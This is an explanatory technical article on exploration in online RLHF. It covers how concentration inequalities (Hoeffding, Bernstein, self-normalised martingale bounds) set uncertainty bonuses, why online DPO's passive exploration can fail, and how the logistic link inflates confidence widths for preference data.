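# Optimism and uncertainty bonuses in online RLHF: how concentration inequalities set the bonus and how practical systems approximate it

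## What is online RLHF, and why would it reward uncertainty?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It normally starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. That model produces pairs of responses, people mark the better one in each pair, and training raises the probability of responses like the preferred ones. In offline RLHF, all the comparisons exist before this training begins. Online RLHF collects them in rounds. In each round, the current model generates responses, a person or another model compares them, and the next update uses the new comparisons.

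Working in rounds lets a learner choose what to ask about next, which a fixed dataset does not allow. It can submit the responses it already rates highest, or responses whose quality it cannot yet predict, since a few of those may be better than anything it has produced so far. Optimistic methods lean towards the second option by adding an uncertainty bonus to a response's estimated reward. This bonus is at least as large as the likely error of the estimate. The idea is decades older than language models and comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes a noisy payoff for that action only. In the language-model version, the action is the whole response, and the learner observes the outcome of a comparison instead of a numerical payoff.

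### One round

A policy, written π(y | x), is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. In the formulation of Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, round t goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x and sample two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the current policy π_t.
2. Ask a preference oracle which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
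3. Refit a reward model, which is a function r(x, y) that scores responses, to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Train the policy to score well under the new reward model. The result is π_{t+1}.

The preference oracle supplies the comparisons. It can be a human annotator, but human labels are expensive, so most experiments use a fixed reward or preference model instead. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one such method, online AI feedback (OAIF), in which a second language model picks between two fresh responses at every training iteration. Practical systems tend to collect a large batch of pairs per round and run only a few rounds.

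Online RLHF, as used here, collects new preferences as well as new responses during training. Standard RLHF is online in a weaker sense. It samples new responses from the current policy throughout training but scores them with a reward model trained on old comparisons. *D2PO* (2024) separates the two cases: such a method is online with respect to the policy but offline with respect to preferences, and its reward signal may get worse as the policy drifts from the responses people originally judged.

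Another reason to keep collecting verdicts is that checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one, as *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) points out. A model that keeps proposing new responses and receiving verdicts on them could therefore learn to write responses that aren't in its training data and that its annotators wouldn't have written. The number of verdicts this takes depends on which responses the model proposes.

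### From comparisons to a policy

Almost all of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Each response has a true reward r⋆(x, y) that nobody observes, and the first response wins a comparison with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards, enters the formula. A gap of zero makes the comparison a coin flip, a gap of 0.5 gives the better response a 62% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing that a comparison could reveal, so the data determine rewards only up to such a constant.

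To estimate the reward, the learner picks the function under which the observed outcomes are most probable. Writing y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser of each pair, this maximum-likelihood estimate minimises

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with the sum running over all pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the fitted reward puts winners well above losers.

Training the policy to maximise the fitted reward and nothing else would push it towards odd responses on which the reward model happens to be wrong. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it was before preference training:

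J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a small β lets the policy move far from where it began.

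This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and serves to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

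Substituting this expression for r into J gives, for a single prompt, β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π = π_r. So π_r is the best policy, and its value is β log Z(x).

In this formula, π_r is very sensitive to β. The odds of one response against another under π_r equal their odds under π_ref multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). For a reward gap of 0.5, the multiplier is about 150 when β = 0.1 and about 7 × 10¹⁰ when β = 0.02.

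Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only reward gaps, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is what remains after substituting the rearranged formula into the maximum-likelihood loss:

L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

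The quantity β log(π/π_ref) replaces the separate reward model, so minimising the loss trains the policy directly, with no reinforcement-learning step. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality if π_ref gives every response some probability, because each reward function then matches exactly one policy, up to a constant that comparisons cannot determine. They used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation.

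Online DPO applies the same loss in rounds. In each round, the learner samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a label, and minimises the DPO loss on the enlarged dataset. This minimisation combines the third and fourth steps of the round.

### Regret, and two ways to explore

To say whether one way of running the rounds beats another, the theory needs a measure of loss. Regret is the total shortfall of the policies actually used against the best policy π⋆, with J computed from the true reward:

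Regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)].

A learner that never improves has the same shortfall in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret instead grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. Another measure, used in some papers, is the number of comparisons the learner needs before at least one of its policies is within a small distance of optimal. A learner that does well on one measure usually does well on the other, but regret also counts the bad responses produced during learning.

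Online DPO as just described has no component that seeks out unfamiliar responses. Its responses vary only because sampling is random, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration. This works well enough when sampling occasionally produces good responses. Updates raise their probability, so later samples contain more of them, and further updates raise it again.

Optimism is a deliberate alternative in which the learner acts on the highest reward estimate that the data still allow. Suppose rewards are measured relative to a fixed baseline response. A familiar response A has an estimated reward of 0.6 with an error of at most 0.05, and a rarely seen response B has an estimate of 0.4 with an error of at most 0.4. A learner that goes by the estimates always picks A. An optimistic learner values A at 0.65 and B at 0.8, so it picks B. If B is worth about 0.8, the learner has found a better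 response than A. If B is worth 0.3, further comparisons lower its estimate and its error bound until its optimistic value falls below 0.65, and the learner returns to A. The optimistic choice therefore either earns a high reward or yields information that stops the learner from repeating the mistake.

The bonus works because overrating a response is easier to correct than underrating it. A learner that overrates a response will choose it and collect data that correct the estimate, but a learner that underrates a response may never choose it again and so never collect those data. The bonus turns underestimates into overestimates, which the learner can then correct. It should depend only on epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. Comparisons between two equally good responses will split evenly no matter how many are collected, so this randomness should not increase the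 bonus.

### How passive exploration can fail

Xie and colleagues give the sharpest form of the argument against passive exploration, using an example with one prompt and two possible responses. The better response has reward 1 and the other has reward ½. The reference policy produces the better response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), and the learner's policy class contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy.

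Online DPO starts at the reference policy and samples two responses. Almost always, both are the worse response. The two texts being compared are then identical, so the log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel and the loss equals log 2 under either policy. In the proof, the learner breaks this tie by keeping the reference policy, so the next round starts from the same place. The chance of drawing the worse response twice in a round is (1 − ε)², so the chance that this continues for 1/(2ε) rounds is about 1/e, or 37%.

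Substituting for ε shows that, for any β below ⅛ log 2 (about 0.087), online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the optimal value of J for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 260 at β = 0.02, and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The shortfall of 1/8 is conservative, since the actual gap between the two policies in this example is close to 3/8 when β is small. Even at 1/8 per round, the 260 rounds at β = 0.02 add up to a regret of more than 32.

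Moving the policy from the reference to one that nearly always gives the better response incurs a KL penalty of about β log(1/ε), which is exactly 1/8 here however small β is. The move raises the reward by almost ½, so the optimal policy nearly always gives the better response. But the time a passive learner waits to see that response even once grows with 1/ε, which equals e^(1/(8β)) and is therefore exponential in 1/β. Even when the better response appears opposite the worse one, it wins that comparison only 62% of the time.

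The assumption that the model stays put at a tie matches what ordinary training would do. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is proportional to the gradient of log π(y_w | x) minus the gradient of log π(y_l | x). This difference is zero when both responses are the same text, so a model that starts at the reference policy and trains by gradient descent on such pairs stays there.

Other features of the construction are further from practice. A real model hardly ever samples the same long response twice, and a comparison between two mediocre answers still changes the model's parameters, which may shift the probability of better answers that it has not yet produced. Rafailov and colleagues' default β of 0.1, which Xie and colleagues also used in their experiments, lies just above the range that the proposition covers. However, only the size of β relative to the rewards matters, so if both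 rewards in the example are multiplied by 5, β = 0.1 produces the same 260 rounds that β = 0.02 produced before. Whether a given model faces a similar situation depends on how often it already produces good responses, and several analyses show that passive sampling can suffice when it does so often enough.

In the proposition's example, online DPO fails even though it samples from its current policy in every round, because the reference policy hardly covers the response that matters. Stale data therefore doesn't explain the failure, although many experiments had found that offline DPO does worse than methods that sample from the current policy. Collecting larger batches between updates doesn't change the conclusion.

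An optimistic learner tries the better response straight away. Its past comparisons give no information about that response, so the most favourable reward estimate consistent with them is high, and the learner submits the response for comparison with the familiar one. After around 70 such comparisons, a win rate of 62% is two standard errors above 50%, and the number of comparisons needed does not depend on β. XPO, Xie and colleagues' own optimistic variant of DPO, has a guarantee without the exponential dependence on 1/β.

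### What an optimistic learner needs

The learner has to determine how large the bonus should be. If the bonus is smaller than the real error, the learner can permanently reject a good response, just as it can with no bonus. If the bonus is far too large, the learner keeps requesting comparisons for responses that the data have almost ruled out. Because the learner never observes the error, it needs a bound that holds with high probability for every response and in every round, and it has to compute that bound from data shaped by its own earlier choices.

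The second difficulty is obtaining such a bound for a neural network. Cen and colleagues consider confidence intervals extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary networks, and more so for large language models. They give this as a key reason why earlier online methods had no exploration mechanism. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, judge that explicit uncertainty estimates generally require too much computation at that scale. According to Xie and colleagues, the earlier algorithms with guarantees either assume a much simpler reward than a language model has or are impossible to run faithfully. The simple case is still the place to begin, because the learner can calculate the bonus exactly when the reward is a linear function of known features.

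## How does a concentration inequality set the size of a bonus?

Suppose first that the learner has only K actions and observes their rewards directly. Each time it picks action i, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 with a fixed but unknown mean μ_i. Its estimate μ̂_i is the average reward from that action so far. The bonus has to cover the error |μ̂_i − μ_i|, which the learner can't observe. A concentration inequality bounds the probability that an average of random numbers differs from its mean by more than a given amount. Setting this bound equal to an acceptable probability that the error exceeds the bonus, and solving for the amount, gives the size of the bonus.

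### From a failure probability to an error

The standard inequality comes from Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the two-sided version in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* becomes

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

If the rewards span a range of width c instead of 1, the exponent is −2nε²/c². The bound depends on the reward distribution only through this width. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

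Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ′ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) ).

With δ′ = 0.05 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.136 with probability 95%. That covers one action at one moment, but the learner consults every estimate in every round, and a single bad one can mislead it. The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With K actions and up to T observations of each, there are KT averages that could go wrong. Allowing each of them a failure probability of δ/(KT) keeps the total at δ, and the bonus after n observations is

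b(n) = √( ln(2KT/δ) / (2n) ).

The union bound must cover every possible n because Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed n, while the learner chooses how often to try each action based on the rewards it has seen. We can treat each action's rewards as a list of T draws made in advance, from which the learner reads the next entry whenever it picks that action. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first n entries for each fixed n, so the union bound covers whichever n the learner reaches.

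For 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(4,000,000) ≈ 15.2, and the bonus after 100 observations is √(15.2/200) ≈ 0.28. This is only about twice the 0.136 needed for a single average, although the guarantee covers 100,000 averages at once. With seven or fewer observations, the bonus exceeds 1, the whole range of the rewards, so the learner can cap it at 1.

### Why optimism limits regret

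The learner now tries every action once and then always picks the action with the largest μ̂ + b. This is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. Suppose every one of the KT bounds holds, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let a⋆ be the best action and a_t the action that the learner picks in round t. Then:

1. μ(a⋆) ≤ μ̂(a⋆) + b(a⋆), because the bound holds for the best action.
2. μ̂(a⋆) + b(a⋆) ≤ μ̂(a_t) + b(a_t), because the learner picked the action with the largest sum.
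3. μ̂(a_t) + b(a_t) ≤ μ(a_t) + 2b(a_t), because the bound holds for the chosen action too.

Combining these steps gives μ(a⋆) − μ(a_t) ≤ 2b(a_t), so the regret in each round is at most twice the chosen action's bonus. This doesn't require identifying the best action. If the bonus is too small, the first step can fail.

The inequality also limits how many times the learner can repeat a mistake. In the example, the learner can pick an action that is 0.2 worse than the best only while that action's bonus is at least 0.1, and the bonus drops below 0.1 after 760 observations.

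To bound the total regret, add up the bonuses. An action that the learner picks N times contributes terms proportional to 1/√1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and the sum of the first N such terms is at most 2√N. Summed over actions, the √N terms are largest when the learner divides its T rounds evenly, and then they come to √(KT). Allowing a regret of 1 for each action's first trial,

Regret(T) ≤ K + √( 8KT ln(2KT/δ) ).

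This bound matches the square-root rate up to a logarithmic factor. For the 10 actions and 10,000 rounds above, it limits regret to about 3,500, or 0.35 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to 0.04 per round.

The same three steps work for the KL-penalised objective J, since the penalty depends on the policy and not on which reward function is correct. The penalty also makes a faster rate possible. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove that if a policy is optimal for an optimistic reward (one that is nowhere below the true reward), its shortfall is at most a constant times the average squared gap between the two rewards. For the KL penalty, the constant is 1/β. The gap is at most 2b, so a round's regret is at most about 4b²/β. Squared bonuses fall like 1/n, and their sum grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

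The bound with the faster rate, 4b²/β, is smaller than 2b only when b is below β/2. With β = 0.1 and the bonuses of the example, b falls below β/2 only after more than 3,000 observations of an action, while 10,000 rounds give an average of 1,000 per action.

### A bonus that uses the variance

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the noisiest rewards that fit in the range, which are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, with a variance of 1/4. Many rewards vary much less. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance v as a further input:

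P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −nε² / (2v + 2ε/3) ).

Writing ℓ for ln(2KT/δ), the same steps lead to the bonus

√(2vℓ/n) + 2ℓ/(3n).

The first term shrinks with the standard deviation √v. The second doesn't depend on the variance, but it falls like 1/n and soon becomes small. With ℓ = 15.2 as before, the bonuses are:

| Observations | Hoeffding | Bernstein, standard deviation 0.1 | Bernstein, standard deviation 0.5 |
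|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.097 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.029 |

Knowing that the rewards have low variance cuts the bonus by about two thirds at 1,000 observations. At 10 observations, the Bernstein bonus is larger than one that ignores variance, even for low-variance rewards, because such a small sample may miss a rare large value. A learner that does not know the variance can estimate it from the same data, but this makes the constants in the bonus somewhat larger.

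### Replacing counts with features

Because language models rarely repeat a long response, a bonus that depends on how often the learner has tried each response would stay at its maximum. The learner has to transfer what it learns from one response to similar ones. The simplest assumption that allows this is a linear reward, r⋆(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀθ⋆, where φ(x, y) is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ⋆ is an unknown list of d weights.

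In round s the learner observes y_s = φ_sᵀθ⋆ + η_s, where η_s is noise. Ridge regression estimates the weights by minimising the squared prediction errors plus λ‖θ‖², a penalty that keeps the solution stable when data are scarce. The solution is

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ φ_s y_s, with V_t = λI + Σ φ_s φ_sᵀ,

where both sums run over the rounds up to t. The matrix V_t records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. Substituting the formula for y_s splits the error into a part due to noise and a part due to the penalty:

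θ̂_t − θ⋆ = V_t⁻¹S_t − λV_t⁻¹θ⋆, where S_t = Σ η_s φ_s.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error in the predicted reward of any response with features φ:

|φᵀθ̂_t − φᵀθ⋆| ≤ √(φᵀV_t⁻¹φ) · ( √(S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t) + √λ ‖θ⋆‖ ).

The learner can compute the first factor, which measures how poorly past data cover φ. If each action has its own feature, this factor equals 1/√(λ + n), so it generalises the 1/√n of the Hoeffding bonus. The second factor is the same for every response, so a single bound, the confidence width w_t, applies to all of them.

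### Why adaptively chosen data need a martingale bound

The learner knows λ and can assume a bound on ‖θ⋆‖, so only the accumulated noise S_t remains to be bounded. The learner picks φ_s after seeing earlier rewards, so the terms of S_t depend on one another and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly.

An average reward can be biased when the learner uses earlier rewards to decide whether to sample again. For example, an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner tries it a second time only if the first reward was 1. The average is then 0 half the time, and otherwise 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its expected value is 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. The bias is downward because a second reward can lower an average of 1, but the learner never collects one that could raise an average of 0.

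The sum of the deviations from the true mean has no such bias. The learner decides whether to try again before it sees the second reward, so that reward's deviation is zero on average whatever the first reward was, and the expected sum is zero. A running sum is a martingale if each new increment has an expected value of zero given the past. S_t is also a martingale if the learner fixes φ_s before the noise η_s arrives. The imagined lists of rewards avoided the problem for K separate actions, but arbitrary feature vectors offer no comparable list of cases. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) names three earlier papers whose proofs went wrong because they overlooked how the learner's choices depend on earlier rewards.

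Their own theorem assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy this with R = 1/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once,

S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t ≤ 2R² ln( √(det V_t / det λI) / δ ).

This is a self-normalised bound, since the matrix V_t that scales the noise comes from the same data as the noise.

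The proof is short enough to outline for R = 1. Pick any fixed vector u and define M_t(u) = exp(uᵀS_t − ½ Σ(uᵀφ_s)²), which starts at 1. Each round multiplies it by exp(η_s uᵀφ_s − ½(uᵀφ_s)²), and the sub-Gaussian assumption keeps the expected value of this factor at or below 1, however the learner chose φ_s. The expected value of M_t(u) therefore never exceeds 1. Averaging M_t(u) over vectors u from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ gives exactly

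√(det λI / det V_t) · exp(½ S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t).

This average also has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the theorem for a single round. To cover all rounds, the proof applies the argument at the first round in which the bound fails, if there is one. This replaces a union bound over rounds, so the learner no longer needs to know T in advance.

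The same technique improves the bonus for separate actions. In the 10-action example, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' interval is about 0.20 after 100 observations, compared with 0.28 using Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

### The confidence ellipsoid

If the user supplies a number B that is at least ‖θ⋆‖, the self-normalised bound gives the width

w_t = R √( 2 ln( √(det V_t / det λI) / δ ) ) + √λ B.

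With the same probability, θ⋆ lies in every round within the set of weights θ for which √((θ − θ̂_t)ᵀV_t(θ − θ̂_t)) ≤ w_t. This set is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, short in directions with plenty of data and long in directions with little. An optimistic learner values each response by the most favourable θ in the ellipsoid. The maximum has a closed form:

max φᵀθ = φᵀθ̂_t + w_t √(φᵀV_t⁻¹φ).

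Taking a response's highest value over the ellipsoid is therefore the same as adding a bonus to its estimated value. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the name OFUL, short for optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits, for the algorithm that picks the response with the highest sum of estimate and bonus.

For example, suppose there are two features, with λ = 1, R = 1/2, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, and that 100 past observations had features (1, 0) and four had (0, 1). Then V is diagonal with entries 101 and 5, and the width is 2.75. A response with features (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.27, and one with features (0, 1) gets 1.23. A response with features (0.6, 0.8) gets 1.00, even though the learner has never observed that combination, because most of its reward depends on the second feature, for which the learner has little data.

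The constants in the width matter a great deal in practice. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues simulated a problem with two features, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, and compared OFUL with ConfidenceBall, an earlier optimistic algorithm that uses a looser inequality. After 10,000 rounds in this setting, the width is about 25 for ConfidenceBall and about 1.6 for OFUL (with λ = 1). They report that OFUL reduced regret by an order of magnitude, although the two algorithms' theoretical rates differ only by a logarithmic factor.

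### The elliptical potential lemma

The three-step argument carries over to the ellipsoid, and the regret of round t is at most 2w√(φ_tᵀV⁻¹φ_t), with w and V computed from the data before that round. What remains is to add up the terms under the square root. The elliptical potential lemma does this. If every feature vector has length at most 1 and λ is at least 1, then

Σ φ_tᵀV_{t−1}⁻¹φ_t ≤ 2 ln(det V_T / det λI) ≤ 2d ln(1 + T/(dλ)).

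The first inequality holds because a new observation with features φ multiplies det V by 1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ, so each poorly covered query makes the determinant noticeably larger. The second holds because the eigenvalues of V_T add up to at most dλ + T, so their product, det V_T, is at most (λ + T/d)^d.

The lemma in effect limits how many times a learner can meet something unfamiliar. With 10 features, 10,000 rounds and λ = 1, the coverage term √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) can be 1/2 or more in at most 309 rounds, whatever order the queries arrive in. The limit is this low because each response is represented by only 10 numbers.

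Combining the lemma with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Regret(T) ≤ 2w_T √( 2dT ln(1 + T/(dλ)) ).

Since w_T grows like √d, the regret grows like d√T up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of possible responses, which is its main advantage for language models.

The guarantee can be uninformative at realistic sample sizes. With 10 features, R = 1/2, B = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula's limit on total regret is higher than the worst possible learner's regret for about the first 18,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the limit still averages 0.2 per round. Language-model features usually number in the hundreds or thousands, so in that setting the formula shows which quantities matter but can't predict performance.

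Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a better rate than the worst-case d√T when the data cover feature space evenly. They assume that in every round the expected value of φφᵀ, where φ is the feature difference of a response pair, is at least γ in every direction, and obtain a leading exploration term of order √(dT/γ). But they also assume that the feature vectors have length at most 1, which forces γ to be at most 1/d. The new term is therefore at least d√T, and even perfectly uniform coverage only matches the worst-case rate, up to logarithms.

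The determinant also indicates how often the learner needs to update. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analyse a version of OFUL that recomputes its optimistic weights only when det V has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update. This multiplies the main term of the regret bound by √(1 + C). With 10 features, 10,000 rounds and C = 1, the learner updates fewer than 100 times. In their simulation, such a version had similar regret with about 350 times less computation. This gives some support for the large batches used in online RLHF, although the method ends each batch based on the information gained rather than after a fixed number of pairs.

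### What the user still has to supply

The inequality determines the form of the bonus, which is a width multiplied by a coverage term that falls like 1/√n. The numbers of actions and rounds appear inside a logarithm. The user has to provide the remaining inputs, some of which affect the bonus far more than others.

Lowering the failure probability δ raises the bonus only slightly. In the 10-action example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the bonus after 100 observations from 0.28 to 0.31. But δ also determines what kind of guarantee the learner gets. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, for separate actions and a fixed δ, regret stays below a constant forever with probability 1 − δ. Lai and Robbins had proved that expected regret must grow at least in proportion to ln T. The two results are compatible because, with the remaining probability δ, the learner may settle on a bad action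 and incur regret in every round. Setting δ = 1/T makes this rare enough to control the expected regret, but the regret bound then grows with ln T.

Uncertainty about which reward function is correct also often adds little to the bonus. When the learner has a finite list of N candidate reward functions instead of linear features, Wu and colleagues use a squared width of 4e·ln(NT/δ) for RLHF, where e ≈ 2.718. For T = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, going from a million candidates to a trillion raises the width from 16.8 to 20.8. But the true reward has to be on the list, just as the linear analysis requires a reward that is exactly linear in the chosen features.

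The scale of the rewards has a much larger effect. The Hoeffding bonus is proportional to the range, so a user who states a range of 10 when the rewards span 1 gets a bonus ten times too large. In the two-feature example, raising B from 1 to 3 increases the width from 2.75 to 4.75. Stating too small a value is worse, because the true weights may then lie outside the ellipsoid and nothing in the width formula would reveal the error. A larger λ shrinks the coverage term but multiplies B by a larger number, so a good value of B is still needed. The scale matters even more when the data are comparisons instead of rewards, because Zhang and colleagues have to divide the same width by a number that can shrink exponentially as B grows.

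## What changes when the learner sees comparisons instead of rewards?

The linear analysis extends to comparisons with two changes. First, each data point is a pair of responses, so the bonus has to measure uncertainty about a pair. Second, the outcome is a win or a loss, and the probability of a win is a logistic function of the reward gap. The logistic link multiplies the confidence width by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

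Both problems are older than RLHF for language models. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory to dueling bandits, in which a learner picks two actions per round and observes only which one wins. The earliest paper it cites on this problem is by Yue and colleagues (2012). By 2020 researchers had extended the setting to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, and Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) added exploration bonuses for linear models. The bonuses in online RLHF theory adapt these constructions to prompts and responses.

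### A bonus for a pair of responses

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so no number of them can bound the error in a single response's reward. They can only bound the error in the difference between two responses' rewards, so the natural bonus is a function b(x, y, y′) of a prompt x and two responses to it, y and y′. This still assumes that a reward exists, but Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that preferences can be cyclic, in which case no scalar reward reproduces them.

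With a linear reward r⋆(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀθ⋆, the reward gap between y and y′ is ψᵀθ⋆, where ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is the difference of the two feature vectors. Each comparison contributes one data point with features ψ, and the covariance matrix becomes V_t = λI + Σ ψ_sψ_sᵀ.

The learner's uncertainty about a pair of responses depends on how past comparisons connect them, not just on how often each has appeared. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each with its own feature, and the learner has compared A with B 1,000 times and C with D 1,000 times. With λ = 1, the coverage term √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) is 0.03 for A against B. For A against C it is 1.0, although both have appeared in 1,000 comparisons, because no comparison links A or B to C or D. If the learner then compares A with C 100 times, the term falls to 0.10 for that pair and to 0.11 for B against D, which the learner has never compared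 directly.

Training the policy still requires one number per response. The learner can get it by computing the pair's bonus against a fixed baseline response, or by averaging that bonus over a distribution of comparison responses.

### The width from logistic regression

Let z_s be 1 if the first response of pair s wins and 0 if it loses. The learner estimates θ⋆ by maximum likelihood with a ridge penalty, minimising

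L_t(θ) = −Σ [ z_s ln σ(ψ_sᵀθ) + (1 − z_s) ln(1 − σ(ψ_sᵀθ)) ] + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

This problem has no closed-form solution, so the explicit error formula of ridge regression no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues work from the optimality condition instead. They assume that ‖θ⋆‖ is at most S and that every ψ has length at most 1, so no reward gap exceeds S, and they minimise L_t over weights of length at most S. Below, Δ is the error θ̂_t − θ⋆, ε_s = z_s − σ(ψ_sᵀθ⋆) is the noise in comparison s, and g_t = Σ ε_sψ_s is the accumulated noise.

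1. Since θ̂_t minimises L_t, a small step from θ̂_t towards θ⋆ cannot lower the loss. Written out, this condition is

   Σ [σ(ψ_sᵀθ̂_t) − σ(ψ_sᵀθ⋆)] ψ_sᵀΔ + λ‖Δ‖² ≤ g_tᵀΔ − λθ⋆ᵀΔ.

2. Each difference in square brackets equals ψ_sᵀΔ times the slope of σ at some gap between −S and S. The slope σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is smallest at the ends of that interval, where it equals κ = σ(S)(1 − σ(S)). Since κ is below 1, the left-hand side is at least κ ΔᵀV_tΔ.

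3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √(ΔᵀV_tΔ) · ( √(g_tᵀV_t⁻¹g_t) + √λ S ).

4. Dividing both sides by κ√(ΔᵀV_tΔ) leaves a bound on √(ΔᵀV_tΔ). The noise ε_s has an expected value of zero once the learner has fixed the pair, so g_t is a martingale and the self-normalised bound applies to it.

The outcome is their Lemma 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of responses, the estimated gap differs from the true gap by at most w_t√(ψᵀV_t⁻¹ψ), where

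w_t = (1/κ) · ( √λ S + √( 2 ln( √(det V_t / det λI) / δ ) ) ).

Zhang and colleagues state this up to an unspecified constant, but the four steps work with a constant of 1. Apart from the factor 1/κ, the width is the same as for directly observed rewards, with R = 1 and S as the bound on the weights.

### Why near-certain comparisons say little about the gap

The factor 1/κ equals e^S + 2 + e^(−S). The last column of this table shows how many comparisons the learner needs before its bonus falls below S. It assumes the simplest case, with a single feature, ψ = 1 in every comparison, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Until then, a learner that estimates a gap of zero can't rule out any gap in the permitted range.

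| Largest gap S | Chance of an upset at that gap | 1/κ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | about 520 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 | about 76,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | about 1.1 billion |

At a reward gap of 5, the better response wins 99.3% of comparisons, and at a gap of 6 it wins 99.8%. In 1,000 comparisons, the worse response wins about seven times on average at a gap of 5 and two or three times at a gap of 6. The learner can therefore identify the better response long before it can estimate the size of the gap. Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the error in a reward gap is roughly the error in the win probability divided by the slope of the logistic function at that gap. They expect large gaps wherever one response almost always beats another, for example on questions with a unique correct answer.

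Part of the extra data requirement is real, because larger reward gaps take more comparisons to estimate. After n comparisons of one pair whose better member wins with probability p, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 comparisons at a gap of 0, about 600 at a gap of 5 and about 88,000 at a gap of 10.

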